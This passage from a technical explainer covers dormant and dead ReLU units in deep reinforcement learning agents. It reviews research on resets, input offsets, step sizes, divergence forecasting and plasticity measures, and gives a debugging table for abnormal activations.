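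Dormant units may also make later learning harder. Sokar and colleagues took a network with many dormant units from a DQN agent and trained it to copy the outputs of a better agent. The network got worse as training went on, while a new network with random weights kept improving. The networks also differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy.

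### Resetting dormant units

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), resets dormant units during training. In DQN it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 updates, compute each unit's dormancy score on a batch of 64 inputs.
2. For each unit at or below the threshold, draw new random incoming weights from the distribution that was used at the start of training.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero.

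The third step prevents the reset from disturbing the policy. A dead unit contributes nothing to the next layer, and the new unit contributes nothing at first either because its outgoing weights are zero. It can still learn because its output is now positive on some inputs, which gives its outgoing weights nonzero gradients. Once those weights move away from zero, gradients reach the incoming weights too. Agents did worse when the researchers gave the outgoing weights random values instead.

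On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the drop in performance at high replay ratios. At a replay ratio of 1, it also did better than weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at each step) and periodically resetting the last layer. Performance collapsed when the researchers instead reset randomly chosen units or the most active ones, so the benefit depends on choosing inactive units and isn't just a result of adding randomness.

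ReDo did not improve SAC on the simulated robots, although it avoided the losses that the two alternatives usually caused. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, were much larger than these tasks required. They tested this by narrowing the layers for a four-legged robot called Ant. ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472 at half width, and from 2,016 to 2,114 at a quarter width. With five seeds, the reported ranges overlap at both widths, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. If it is right, an oversized policy can lose many units before its return changes noticeably.

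### A robot that forgets how to walk

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer experiment, using PPO to train a simulated ant to run forwards by controlling the torque at eight joints. In one version of the task, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with each later change and eventually failed completely.

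The ant also failed when the floor's friction stayed the same. Averaged over 30 runs, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. By then most of the network's units had become dormant, the layers used fewer independent directions, and the weights had grown steadily. A developer who saw only the reward curve might well look for a bug in the simulator, although the algorithm was standard and the task had not changed.

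Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the collapse. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stopped the weights from growing and reduced the damage, but it kept them so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation, which reinitialises a tiny share of little-used units at every step, worked better when combined with a slight L2 penalty. Without the penalty, its performance depended heavily on the settings.

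As in ReDo, resetting inactive units helped, but these results don't show that dormant units caused the collapse. Weights also grew and rank fell in the same runs, and the best remedy acted on both the units and the weights.

### Inputs far from zero

None of this explains why one network loses a few units and another loses nearly all of them. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) proposes two causes that a developer can measure before training. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, so it deserves more caution than the studies above, but its main experiment is simple and the effect was very large.

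Norton trained PPO agents on three Atari games but kept the encoder, the first part of the network, fixed at random weights. The encoder has three convolutional layers that turn each screen (a stack of four frames) into 3,136 numbers. Training changed only the later layers, beginning with a layer of 64 ReLU units. Because the encoder was frozen, the inputs to this layer were known in advance, and Norton could change them deliberately.

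The first quantity is the offset, which measures how far the inputs lie from zero compared with how much they vary. Write the encoder's outputs as a matrix F with one row per screen. Then

γ(F) = ‖mean(F)‖ / √(tr cov(F))

The offset is the length of the average row divided by the square root of the sum of the columns' variances. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and its rows are (10, 10), (10, 11), (11, 10) and (11, 11). The average row is (10.5, 10.5), which has length 14.8. Each column has a variance of 0.25, so the offset is 14.8 / √0.5 = 21. Subtracting the average row from every row would reduce the offset to zero.

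A unit is on for inputs on one side of a boundary and off for inputs on the other. At the start of training, this boundary is in a random position. If the inputs are scattered around zero, the boundary will probably pass between them, so the unit is on for some and off for others. If they form a tight cloud far from zero, the boundary will probably miss the cloud. The unit is then always on or always off, and a unit that is always off is dead. Norton takes this argument from work by Simon, Adams and Zou on sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's activations into simpler parts.

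The algebra is short. Write each input as x = m + d, where m is the mean input and d is the deviation from it. The unit's sum becomes

z = (w·m + b) + w·d

Only w·d differs between inputs. If the bias starts at zero and the weights are random, the typical sizes of w·m and w·d are proportional to the lengths of m and d. So w·m is typically larger than w·d by a factor roughly equal to the offset.

In Pong, the encoders' outputs had a median offset of 27.5. A rough calculation assumes that the varying part never exceeds three times its typical size. A unit can then switch on and off only if its fixed part is less than 3/27.5, or 11%, of the fixed part's typical size. For normally distributed values this happens about 9% of the time, so around 6 of the 64 units would respond differently to different screens. Of the rest, about 29 would be dead from the start, and another 29 would be on for every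 screen. The units that are always on can still learn, but until their boundaries move into the cloud of encoder outputs, they only compute weighted sums, as they would without a ReLU.

Pong has such a large offset because its background is bright and little on the screen changes. Norton estimates that about 6% of the pixel values change, compared with 32% in Space Invaders, which has a dark background and a median offset of 1.3. A random encoder's filters act on the average screen and the deviations from it in the same way, so the output's offset stays close to that of the pixels.

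The same argument should apply to control policies without an encoder, because their first hidden layer also receives inputs that training can't change. Suppose a cooling controller reads room temperatures with a mean of 295 kelvin and a standard deviation of 3. That input has an offset of about 98. In degrees Celsius, the mean is 22 and the offset is about 7. Subtracting the mean would reduce the offset to zero. Norton did not test policies of this kind, but the offset of the observations is easy to calculate before training.

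### Steps that are too large

The rough calculation for Pong leaves about 35 units alive at the start of training, but Norton's agents finished with 3 to 6. Most of the remaining losses would have to happen during training, although Norton says the data on the agents can't separate early deaths from later ones.

Norton's second quantity is the step size, meaning how far one update can move a unit's sum. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If all of a unit's weights change in a direction that lowers its sum, the changes add up:

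largest shift ≈ learning rate × number of inputs × typical input size

With a learning rate of 0.00025 and 3,136 inputs of size about 1, a single step can lower the sum by up to 0.78. The limit is 0.016 for a unit in the next layer, which has only 64 inputs. The real shift may be smaller, because Norton measured inputs with a root-mean-square size of 0.29 in an older Breakout experiment. Inputs of that size would reduce the 0.78 limit to about 0.23.

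The changes can easily line up in this way. The encoder ends with a ReLU, so its outputs are never negative. In the gradient formula, the factors other than xⱼ are the same for all of a unit's weights, so on any one screen their gradients all have the same sign or are zero. When the inputs form a tight cloud, they are all close to their mean, so an update changes the sum by nearly the same amount on every screen. A unit can go from always on to always off within a few steps and then receive no more updates. If the inputs were centred on zero, an update that lowered the sum on some screens would raise it on others.

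The evidence for the step size is weaker than for the offset. In Breakout agents with frozen encoders, the layer with 3,136 inputs lost a median of 75% of its units, and the next layer lost 27%. The first of these layers lost more under 12 of the 15 counting rules that Norton tried. But a different theory, in which earlier ReLU layers accumulate more negative weight than later ones, also predicts this. When Norton divided the first trained layer's learning rate by 49, between 36 and 46 of its 64 units survived, compared with 9 to 26 at the normal rate. The agents with more live units scored lower, but this doesn't show that the extra units were useless, because the smaller learning rate may have slowed the agents' learning.

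### Subtracting the average screen

To test the offset in Pong, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen before it reached the encoder. This reduced the offset, which had been between 23 and 33, to about 0.7. The six agents used the same encoders in both cases, but with the subtraction they finished with 59 to 63 live units instead of 3 to 6. Norton counts a unit as alive if its sum is positive on at least 1% of the test screens, so a few of the "dead" units may still have fired occasionally.

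Subtracting the average screen changes the picture as well as the offset, so Norton also tried leaving the screens unchanged and adding a fixed vector to the encoder's output. Between 56 and 63 units survived when this lowered the offset, compared with only 2 or 3 when it raised the offset.

The agents also learned much faster after the subtraction. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and none of the agents with a frozen encoder and unaltered screens reached 18 in 50 million steps. With the subtraction, all six reached it within 5 million, about as soon as agents with normally trained encoders. The table gives Norton's lowest and highest results over six networks for each setting.

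| Encoder | Average screen subtracted | Pong: million steps to a score of 18 | Pong: live units of 64 | Breakout: average training score | Breakout: live units of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | Not reached in 50 | 3–6 | 15–27 | 9–26 |
| Frozen | Yes | 3.3–4.6 | 59–63 | 21–24 | 30–37 |
| Trained | No | 2.8–4.6 | 63–64 | 219–241 | 43–55 |
| Trained | Yes | 1.7–2.3 | 64 | 226–254 | 42–53 |

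The results in Breakout were less encouraging. The subtraction kept more units alive, and the agents reached a score of 10 three to five times sooner, but their average scores did not clearly improve and remained far below those of agents with trained encoders. On screens from random play, an offset of 2.9 to 4.2 remained after the subtraction, and Norton did not test whether removing it would have helped. Dead units may have been only a small part of the problem, since random filters may represent this game poorly.

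Raising the offset in Breakout cut the median agent's live units from 16, with unaltered encoders, to between 0 and 2 at each of four higher offsets. Average scores fell from about 21 to about 2. But the relationship was less regular than Norton had predicted. The rank correlation between offset and live units was −0.75, short of the −0.8 standard Norton had set before the experiment.

Dead units can recover, as they did in the agents with trained encoders. In Pong, the number of live units fell to between 16 and 23 within the first 500,000 steps and then rose to 63 or 64. Over the same period, training lowered the offset of the encoder's output from more than 23 to about 0.4. This is consistent with changes in earlier layers reviving dead units, but Norton did not test whether the falling offset caused the recovery. A low number of live units early in training may therefore be temporary,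 at least when the earlier layers are still learning.

The results also call for caution because the networks were small, there were only three games, and most settings had one run per encoder. Three runs with the same Breakout encoder differed by up to 7 live units, which is far too little to explain the Pong result but enough to obscure smaller differences. Norton also did not switch off units in the Pong agents to check whether the live units were the ones the agents relied on, a check that failed in three other experiments.

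In the agents, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, and larger inputs make each training step larger. The only experiment that kept the size fixed was Norton's, which trained sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. No units were dead at the end of training when the mean was removed, but 23% were dead at twice the original offset and 99% at eight times. Most of the dead units had been alive at the start, and at the higher offsets most of the deaths happened within the first 50 steps. This supports the view that the offset itself causes units to die, though the evidence comes from a very different kind of network.

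The offset also depends on the probe set. The same Breakout encoders had offsets of about 3 on a mixture of random and expert play, but 13 to 18 on random play alone.

### Which layer loses its units

An average over the whole network can hide a layer that has almost stopped working. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) examined Atari agents whose layers were four times wider than usual, and which played worse than the normal agents. The encoder had few dormant units, but the fully connected layers after it had many. Sokar and Castro also tried widening only the first layer after the encoder, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one. This network performed about as badly, so the problem seemed to come from the connection between the encoder and that layer. *Impoola* (2025), a study of PPO agents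 in a different set of video games, also reports that dormant units were especially common in the layer that receives the encoder's flattened output.

Sokar and Castro reduced the number of dormant units with global average pooling, which replaces each of the encoder's output maps with its average. In an encoder like Norton's, with 64 maps of 7 × 7 positions, this would cut the next layer's inputs from 3,136 to 64 and reduce the largest shift per step in proportion. Pooling doesn't necessarily lower the offset, and can even raise it, because averaging smooths out variation but leaves a uniform mean intact. Pooling's benefit therefore fits Norton's step-size argument better than the offset argument, although Sokar and Castro tested neither.

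Norton's agents with trained encoders did not show the same concentration. In an older Breakout experiment, the first layer after the encoder kept a median of 53 of its 64 units and the next layer kept 56. Norton notes that Sokar and Castro used a value-based algorithm rather than PPO, but *Impoola* found the concentration with PPO too, so the algorithm alone can't account for the difference. Layer width or encoder design might explain it. Until someone tests this, it is safer to count dormant units in each layer than to assume they are concentrated in the first one after the encoder.

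## What a count of inactive units predicts

A layer full of inactive units does not always mean that the agent is failing. Decent evidence supports that reading, but a large set of experiments from 2026 shows that it can be badly wrong. It involves confusing the question of whether training is about to diverge with the question of whether the agent is learning more slowly than it could.

### Evidence that inactive units go with poor learning

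In Sokar and colleagues' DQN agents, higher replay ratios led to more dormant units and lower scores. Most of the units in Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant were dormant by the time it could no longer walk. Resets provide further evidence that dormant units are linked to poor performance, because ReDo helped when it reset dormant units and did harm when it reset random ones.

Moalla and colleagues found a similar decline in PPO on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. The effective rank of the agents' features fell, and it fell further when the training data changed more. Eventually the actor's performance collapsed, whether or not the critic was still doing well.

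PPO has a safeguard that should prevent sudden collapses. Once an update has changed the probability of a sampled action by more than a set proportion, often 20%, PPO removes the incentive to change it further. But it applies this limit to each sampled state separately. If the features of different states have become nearly identical, an update meant for one state also changes the action probabilities in the others, and the limit stops working. Moalla and colleagues found that the failing limit and the collapsing features made each other worse.

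In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated drones to provide communication coverage after a disaster. The drones shared one policy, and the demand on the ground changed repeatedly during training. With ordinary multi-agent PPO, 40–45% of the units were dormant. Resetting selected units reduced this to 10–20% and raised the average return over the middle half of the results by 24.9%.

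These results show that inactive units often accompany poor learning and that resets can help, but not that a developer can use the count from one run to predict how that run will end.

### Critics that learn with most of their units dead

Bu and colleagues tested that kind of prediction on 612 training runs, 67 of which repeat or continue other runs. Most runs used SAC, and the rest used TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a similar algorithm whose actor outputs a single action instead of probabilities. The agents controlled five simulated MuJoCo robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid.

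The researchers chose settings that make training unstable. The actor and critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, eight times the usual width, and no normalisation. The replay ratio was between 2 and 16, compared with DQN's usual 0.25.

Every 500 to 2,000 steps, the training program recorded the return, the critic's loss and the average absolute value estimate, written |Q|. It also ran the critic on a fixed probe set and recorded the effective rank and the share of dormant units in its last hidden layer. A guard checked the critic after every update and stopped the run if the loss exceeded 100 million, |Q| exceeded 1 million, or either was no longer finite. Runs it stopped count as diverged here.

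The table covers 234 SAC runs with a limit of 30,000 steps. The second column gives the median share of dead units at the end of the runs, as a range over the four replay ratios. The other columns give the number of runs that diverged.

| Task | Dead units | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 77–78% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 |
| Walker2d | 82% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
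| Ant | 51–52% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Hopper | 41% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid | 47–70% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

On Walker2d, 82% of units were dead both at ratio 2, where no run diverged, and at ratio 16, where every run did. HalfCheetah critics had far more dead units than Ant critics, yet none of them diverged.

The HalfCheetah agents also kept learning. At a replay ratio of 16, their median return rose from about 25 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to 426 at step 60,000, while |Q| stayed in the hundreds. These returns are low for HalfCheetah, and Bu and colleagues say their results do not measure what well-tuned SAC can do. But the improvement shows that a critic can still be useful when three quarters of its units are inactive.

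It is less clear how long this lasts. Bu and colleagues continued four HalfCheetah runs to 200,000 steps, and three ended at or near their best return. The fourth fell from a best return of 932 to −355, and the guard never stopped it. Its |Q| had climbed above 6,000, while |Q| in the other three never exceeded 306.

### Forecasting divergence

At a replay ratio of 4 and a longer limit of 80,000 steps, 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs diverged. The runs on each task differed only in seed, so Bu and colleagues could test which early measurement distinguished the runs that would diverge. They took the measurements at step 15,000, 10,000 steps after learning began and at least 18,000 steps before any run diverged.

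They scored each measurement by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen run that diverged received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen run that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. They predicted each run's risk using a simple statistical model fitted to all the other runs on the same task.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | AUC on Walker2d | AUC on Ant |
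|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of the value estimates (logarithm) | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in effective rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Leaving out one run at a time pushes the AUC of a useless measurement below 0.5, so the values below 0.5 do not mean that dormant units protect against divergence. When the left-out run had diverged, the remaining runs had a slightly lower rate of divergence, and the model fitted to them predicted a slightly lower risk for the left-out run. When Bu and colleagues ranked the runs directly by their share of dormant units, the AUC was 0.53 on Walker2d and 0.43 on Ant, which is close to guessing.

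Effective rank was a much better predictor than the dormant share. The table covers only the fall in effective rank after learning had begun. When the researchers also included the large initial drop, the AUC was 0.67 on Walker2d and 0.96 on Ant. That initial drop also occurred in the HalfCheetah runs that never diverged. The later fall tended to start at about the same time as the growth in |Q|, so it gave no earlier warning. Measuring effective rank also requires a probe set, whereas the training program already computes |Q| at every update.

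The growth rate is the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In one group of Walker2d runs, the median slope was 0.16 per 1,000 steps. At that rate, |Q| grows by a factor of 10^1.6, or about 40, over 10,000 steps.

A developer can also compare |Q| with the largest value the rewards allow. With γ = 0.99, as in the cart-pole example, the value of a state cannot exceed 100 times the largest reward per step. When Walker2d runs diverged, |Q| was typically around 200,000, which would require a reward of 2,000 at every step. The median agent in this group had a best return of only about 450. The comparison is rough because SAC's value estimates also include a bonus for random actions, but a developer can make it without calibrating against other runs.

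Bu and colleagues used the growth rate to stop unpromising runs early. On Walker2d this saved 9.9% of the training steps, even after counting the full 80,000 steps as lost for every run stopped by mistake. The same procedure using the share of dormant units wasted 261,000 steps. However, setting the growth-rate threshold took 64 runs and about 4.5 million steps, and the method would need 584 more runs to save that many. The threshold was also specific to the task. The one from Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs.

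The forecast was less reliable in other tests. On Walker2d, the AUC was 0.83 for the first 32 runs, which the researchers had used to choose the measurement window, but only 0.63 for the next 32. With TD3 on the same task, the forecast was not clearly better than guessing.

Divergence may also be rare with ordinary settings. When Bu and colleagues used two layers of 256 units and smaller training batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged within 40,000 steps at a replay ratio of 16. Their results are strong evidence against using dormant units to forecast divergence in very wide critics, but weaker evidence against doing so in standard networks, where no runs diverged.

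### Slow learning is a different problem

The HalfCheetah critics with mostly dead units were learning, but they could have learned faster. In another set of runs, Bu and colleagues reset both critics whenever more than 10% of the units were dormant at τ = 0.1, with at least 8,000 steps between resets. Over the last 10,000 of 60,000 steps, the median return was 877 with resets and 491 without. The agents with resets did better in all six pairs of runs.

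The return dipped after each reset, and over steps 20,000 to 60,000 as a whole, the advantage was too small to be statistically clear. The experiment was also a weak test of using dormant units to trigger resets. Their share was above 10% at every opportunity to reset, so the critics restarted every 8,000 steps. Each reset replaced all of the critics' weights, including those of active units.

In a different experiment, nearly all the units stayed active but the agents learned less. Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the Walker2d critics, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer for each input so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The median share of dormant units at the end of training fell from 83% to about zero, and none of the 32 runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without normalisation. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median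 return near the end was 85 with normalisation and 252 without. A low count of dormant units therefore doesn't guarantee good learning. The result doesn't show that active units are harmful, because layer normalisation changes much more than the number of active units.

Value growth isn't a good measure of learning speed either. Across the 64 Walker2d runs, its correlation with the best return was only 0.14. A developer who wants to know whether a network can still learn has to test that ability more directly.

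Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, did this by giving the network a small extra task during training. They took its current outputs on a set of inputs and added the sine of a random angle to each one. They then measured how much of the error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates:

plasticity = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

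The average square of these random offsets is 0.5, so L_before is about 0.5 for every network, which makes checkpoints easier to compare. If training on the extra task reduces the error to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. A developer can run the test on a copy of the network to avoid affecting the agent.

Bordne and Biedenkapp applied the test to SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks, with varying noise in the observations and actions. On quadruped-run, most agents that failed to beat random behaviour had critics with a catastrophic loss of plasticity. On humanoid-walk, many agents failed even though their critics had lost little plasticity. On walker-run, the easiest task, agents with more plastic critics had slightly worse final performance. Even a direct measure of learning ability does not reliably predict the return, because an agent can fail for other reasons, such as poor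 exploration.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also tracked the largest value estimates. Under strong observation noise, plain SAC's estimates diverged on quadruped-run but not on humanoid-walk. They conclude that divergence causes sudden, severe failure, while plasticity loss alone tends to cause a gradual decline, though they regard diverging values as a possible cause of severe plasticity loss.

### Measuring gradients instead of activations

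Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score called GraMa, short for gradient magnitude. It has the same form as the dormancy score, but it replaces the average activation with the average size of the gradient. If gᵢ is the average gradient size at unit i over a batch, then

Gᵢ = gᵢ / [(g₁ + … + g_D) / D]

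A unit is inactive if Gᵢ is at or below a threshold, which is 0.01 in most of the control experiments. The training program has already computed the gradients, so computing the score adds very little work.

Code that follows GraMa's published formula literally could classify dead ReLU units as active, so anyone implementing GraMa should check which gradient the code uses. The formula uses the gradient with respect to the activation h, which is the factor ∂L/∂h in the weight-gradient formula given earlier. This factor can be large even for a dead unit, whose weight gradients are zero only because the slope f′(z) is zero. The proof in the paper includes that slope, so it describes a score based on the gradient that reaches the unit's incoming weights.

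Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activation size can mislead in newer networks. First, a residual network adds a branch's output to a copy of that branch's input. If the branch contributes 0.01 and the copy contributes 2, a recording after the addition shows 2.01, so the branch looks active although it does almost nothing.

Second, normalisation makes each unit's value depend on the rest of its layer. Suppose a unit's weights are all zero, so its sum is always 0, and the other three units in its layer have sums of −4. Layer normalisation turns the 0 into about 1.73 and the other sums into about −0.58. After a ReLU, the unit with zero weights is the only active one.

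The third reason is the activation function. As described earlier, a leaky ReLU or tanh unit can have a small output and still be learning.

In a plain ReLU network trained to classify images, resets based on GraMa and on dormancy (ReDo) worked about equally well, but GraMa did better in more complex networks. Liu and colleagues trained BRO-net, which has residual branches and layer normalisation, to control simulated dogs and humanoids. GraMa resets improved returns on all four tasks, while ReDo did poorly. GraMa also did better than ReDo with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise. In SAC agents with tanh or sigmoid units, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resets.

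Liu and colleagues also removed units from BRO-net during training. Removing those with low GraMa scores reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the agent could do without them. Most of these comparisons used only three or four seeds. The falling share of "inactive" units after GraMa-based resets is also weak evidence by itself, because the same score determined which units were reset.

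Qiu and colleagues measured both activations and gradients in their drone controller. In the policy's first layer, about 45% of the units were dormant, but only about 17% received little gradient. At least half of the dormant units were therefore still receiving gradients, and resetting them could have erased something they were learning. The size of this gap depends on the thresholds, which were 50% of the layer's average activation for dormancy and 8% of the average gradient for receiving little gradient. Their method resets a unit only if it meets both criteria.

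They also found that 5–18% of the units in the policy's layers were dormant for at least one drone but not for all three. The drones shared the same weights, so these differences came entirely from their observations. Recording activations from only one drone would have given a misleading count for the team.

### Networks that are active but cannot learn

A network with few inactive units is not necessarily healthy. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) examined several possible signs of plasticity loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the number of dead units, the rank of the features and the size of the weights did not correlate consistently with plasticity across settings.

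A follow-up by Lyle and colleagues, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), helps to explain why. It identifies several causes, each of which can occur without the others. For example, training on very large target values can damage plasticity. ReLU units can also become nearly linear, like the units in Norton's networks that were on for every screen. These units count as active, but if all units behaved this way, the network would be no more flexible than a single linear layer.

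Wang and colleagues constructed a network that has a high effective rank but cannot learn its task. Suppose there are 100 inputs, with a target of +1 for one, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The outgoing weights of the hidden units all start at zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere. Every unit responds identically to the two inputs with nonzero targets, so their gradients for each outgoing weight cancel and the weight stays at zero. The incoming weights do not change either, because their gradients contain the outgoing weights as a factor. The effective rank is 98, yet gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example proves that a high effective rank does not guarantee learning.

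Wang and colleagues also compared measures on networks that had learned long sequences of prediction tasks. They saved many checkpoints and measured how much further training reduced each one's error on a new task. They then checked how often each measure ranked two checkpoints correctly after one update. The share of active units ranked 67% of pairs correctly on a regression problem and 35% on image classification.

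Their alternative, optimization readiness, was right for 99% and 91%. It divides the squared size of the average gradient by the current loss, then multiplies the result by a measure of how consistent the gradient is between batches. Effective rank was right for 70% and 86%, so it was nearly as good on image classification.

The 35% does not necessarily mean that active units are bad for learning. Wang and colleagues counted ties as errors, which penalises a measure with few possible values. Ties must have been common in the regression network, which had only 10 hidden units. Optimization readiness also had an advantage because it used the correct answers for the new task, while the share of active units used only the inputs. Wang and colleagues tested only supervised learning, so we don't yet know how well the results carry over to reinforcement learning, where the targets keep changing.

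In reinforcement learning, updates could also weaken while the number of active units stays the same. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised agent that fits all its past data before each new episode. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the data (0.1% after 1,000 episodes), so its contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion. They propose sampling recent experience more often to counter this. Real replay buffers usually discard old data, and changing targets also produce gradients, so the decline may be less steep in practice.

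### Interpreting the count in practice

A high count of inactive units in a single recording mostly indicates unused capacity. A completely dead layer is clearly a failure, because the policy then ignores its observations. Otherwise, the developer should compare the count with successful runs of the same network on the same task, since having more than 80% of units inactive may be normal. In a finished policy, dead units do not affect the actions on the states in the probe set. If training will continue, it makes sense to check whether |Q| is growing beyond plausible values and to test whether the network can still learn a small extra task.

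A rising count is a better reason to act, especially if the return has stopped improving. It doesn't point to a coding error, because correct programs produce it too. The developer can try a lower learning rate, fewer updates per step or resets, and judge each change by the return rather than the count. If the return is still improving, it may be better to wait. In Norton's Pong agents with trained encoders, most of the units that died early in training later recovered.

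A sudden jump in the count helps narrow down when something happened. If the probe set is the same, the weights must have changed between the two checkpoints. The cause can be harmless, such as the start of learning. In Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, the share of dormant units was already high enough to trigger a reset 1,000 steps after learning began. A change in the task or its targets can also cause a jump, as it did when Sokar and colleagues shuffled their image labels. If neither applies, the developer should examine the losses, gradients and data from that interval, and rerun that stretch of training with more frequent checkpoints if possible. If there was no training between the two recordings, the cause must be a change to the weights, the preprocessing or the recording code.

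## Tracing abnormal activations to a mistake in the code

The number of inactive units can rise even when the code is correct. Some other activation patterns point to a short list of mistakes, and the table gives a test for each.

| Symptom | Suspects | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer units constant, or nearly so, across states | Unscaled observations; observations that never refresh | Print the mean and spread of each number as it enters the network, and check that it changes from step to step |
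| Negative outputs from a layer that should end in a ReLU | Missing activation function | Feed in the midpoint of two observations and see whether the output is the average of the two original outputs |
| Tanh actions almost always near −1 or 1 | Wrong action scale; exploding weights; unscaled observations | Check the range the environment expects, and compare the weights with an earlier checkpoint |
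| Activations on the probe set unchanged after training updates | Training the wrong network; gradients cut off | Compare each layer's weights before and after one update, and print its gradients |
| Identical activations for different states | Bug in the observations or in the stacking of frames; a completely dead layer | Compare the inputs, then find the first layer where the difference disappears |
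| Infinities or NaN ("not a number") | Division by zero; diverging training | Find the first step and the first layer with such a value |

A mistake in the recording code can produce some of the same symptoms, so it's worth ruling out first. For example, a hook placed before the ReLU records the ReLU's inputs, which are often negative in a healthy network. DQN also computes its training targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which receives the current weights only periodically. A developer who records the target network by accident will see unchanged activations between these updates, even though training works.

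**Missing ReLU.** Without an activation function between them, two layers do no more than one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single set of weighted sums, like Anderson's agent without a hidden layer, which did barely better than random pushing. The midpoint test detects this by comparing a unit's output halfway between two observations with the average of its outputs for those observations. The cart-pole unit from the first section has sums of 0.7 and −0.7 for poles falling right and left, and a sum of 0 halfway between. With a ReLU, its output at the midpoint is 0, but the average of its two outputs is 0.35. Without a ReLU, both numbers are 0. The test needs several pairs of observations because a ReLU unit whose sum is positive for both observations in a pair also looks linear.

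Actions can saturate because the code scales them incorrectly. For example, if a motor accepts torques from −2 to 2 but the code passes on the tanh output without doubling it, the policy can use only half the available torque and may learn to stay at its limit. A value of 3 before the tanh is enough to saturate the output, whereas values in the hundreds suggest exploding weights or unscaled network inputs instead. Saturation isn't always a bug, since the best action in some tasks is full force in one direction or the other.

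**Unchanged activations.** If a layer's gradients are nonzero but its weights stay the same, the developer probably never passed those weights to the optimiser. If the gradients are zero or missing, a line of code may be stopping them from reaching the layer, or all the units in that layer or a later one may be dead. If the weights change but the activations don't, the developer is probably recording activations from a different copy of the network. A deliberately frozen layer, like Norton's encoders, looks the same as an accidentally frozen one.

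**Identical activations.** Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, because one frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. If a bug fills the stack with four copies of the latest frame, two states with the ball in the same place but moving in opposite directions produce identical inputs. A developer can set up such a pair by hand and compare the inputs and activations. If the inputs differ and the activations match only from the third layer onwards, the observations are fine and the third layer is worth checking.

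An undefined calculation such as 0/0 gives NaN, and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. One NaN in an observation can turn every unit in the first layer to NaN, and one update with a NaN loss can do the same to every weight. Checkpoints saved after that don't show where the problem started, so the developer has to go back to the last checkpoint without NaNs and replay the training from there.

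### A cart position in millimetres

Suppose the cart-pole track is 4.8 metres long and a sensor reports the cart's position in millimetres from the left end. The cart stays near the middle, so its position has a mean of 2,400 and a standard deviation of 50. The pole's angle, in radians, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two velocities are in their usual units. The offset is 2,400/50 = 48, because the other three numbers vary too little to affect it.

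If the initial weights and biases are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, a unit might have a weight of 0.1 on the position. At the cart's average position, this weight would contribute 240 to the unit's input, and the cart's movements would typically change that by 5. The cart would have to travel almost to the left end of the track to switch the unit off.

Fewer units can switch on and off at this offset than the 5% or so that Norton's rough calculation gives. The calculation assumes that a unit's fixed and varying parts are independent, but here the same weight multiplies both, so the fixed part is 48 times the varying part in practically every unit. The other observations can turn a unit on and off only if this weight is below about 0.0005, and about one unit in a thousand starts with such a weight. A layer of 32 should therefore have about 16 dead units and 16 that are always on, with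 activations that vary by only about 2%.

The policy also barely responds to the pole. A lean of 0.05 radians changes a unit's sum by at most 0.025, because the largest possible weight is 0.5. Moving the cart by one millimetre changes the sum by 0.1, even when the weight on the position is only 0.1.

Several repairs are possible, but some fix only part of the problem. The table shows what happens to a unit with weights of 0.1 on the position and 0.5 on the angle, leaving out the bias and the velocities.

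| Position supplied as | Fixed part of the sum | Typical change from position | Typical change from angle |
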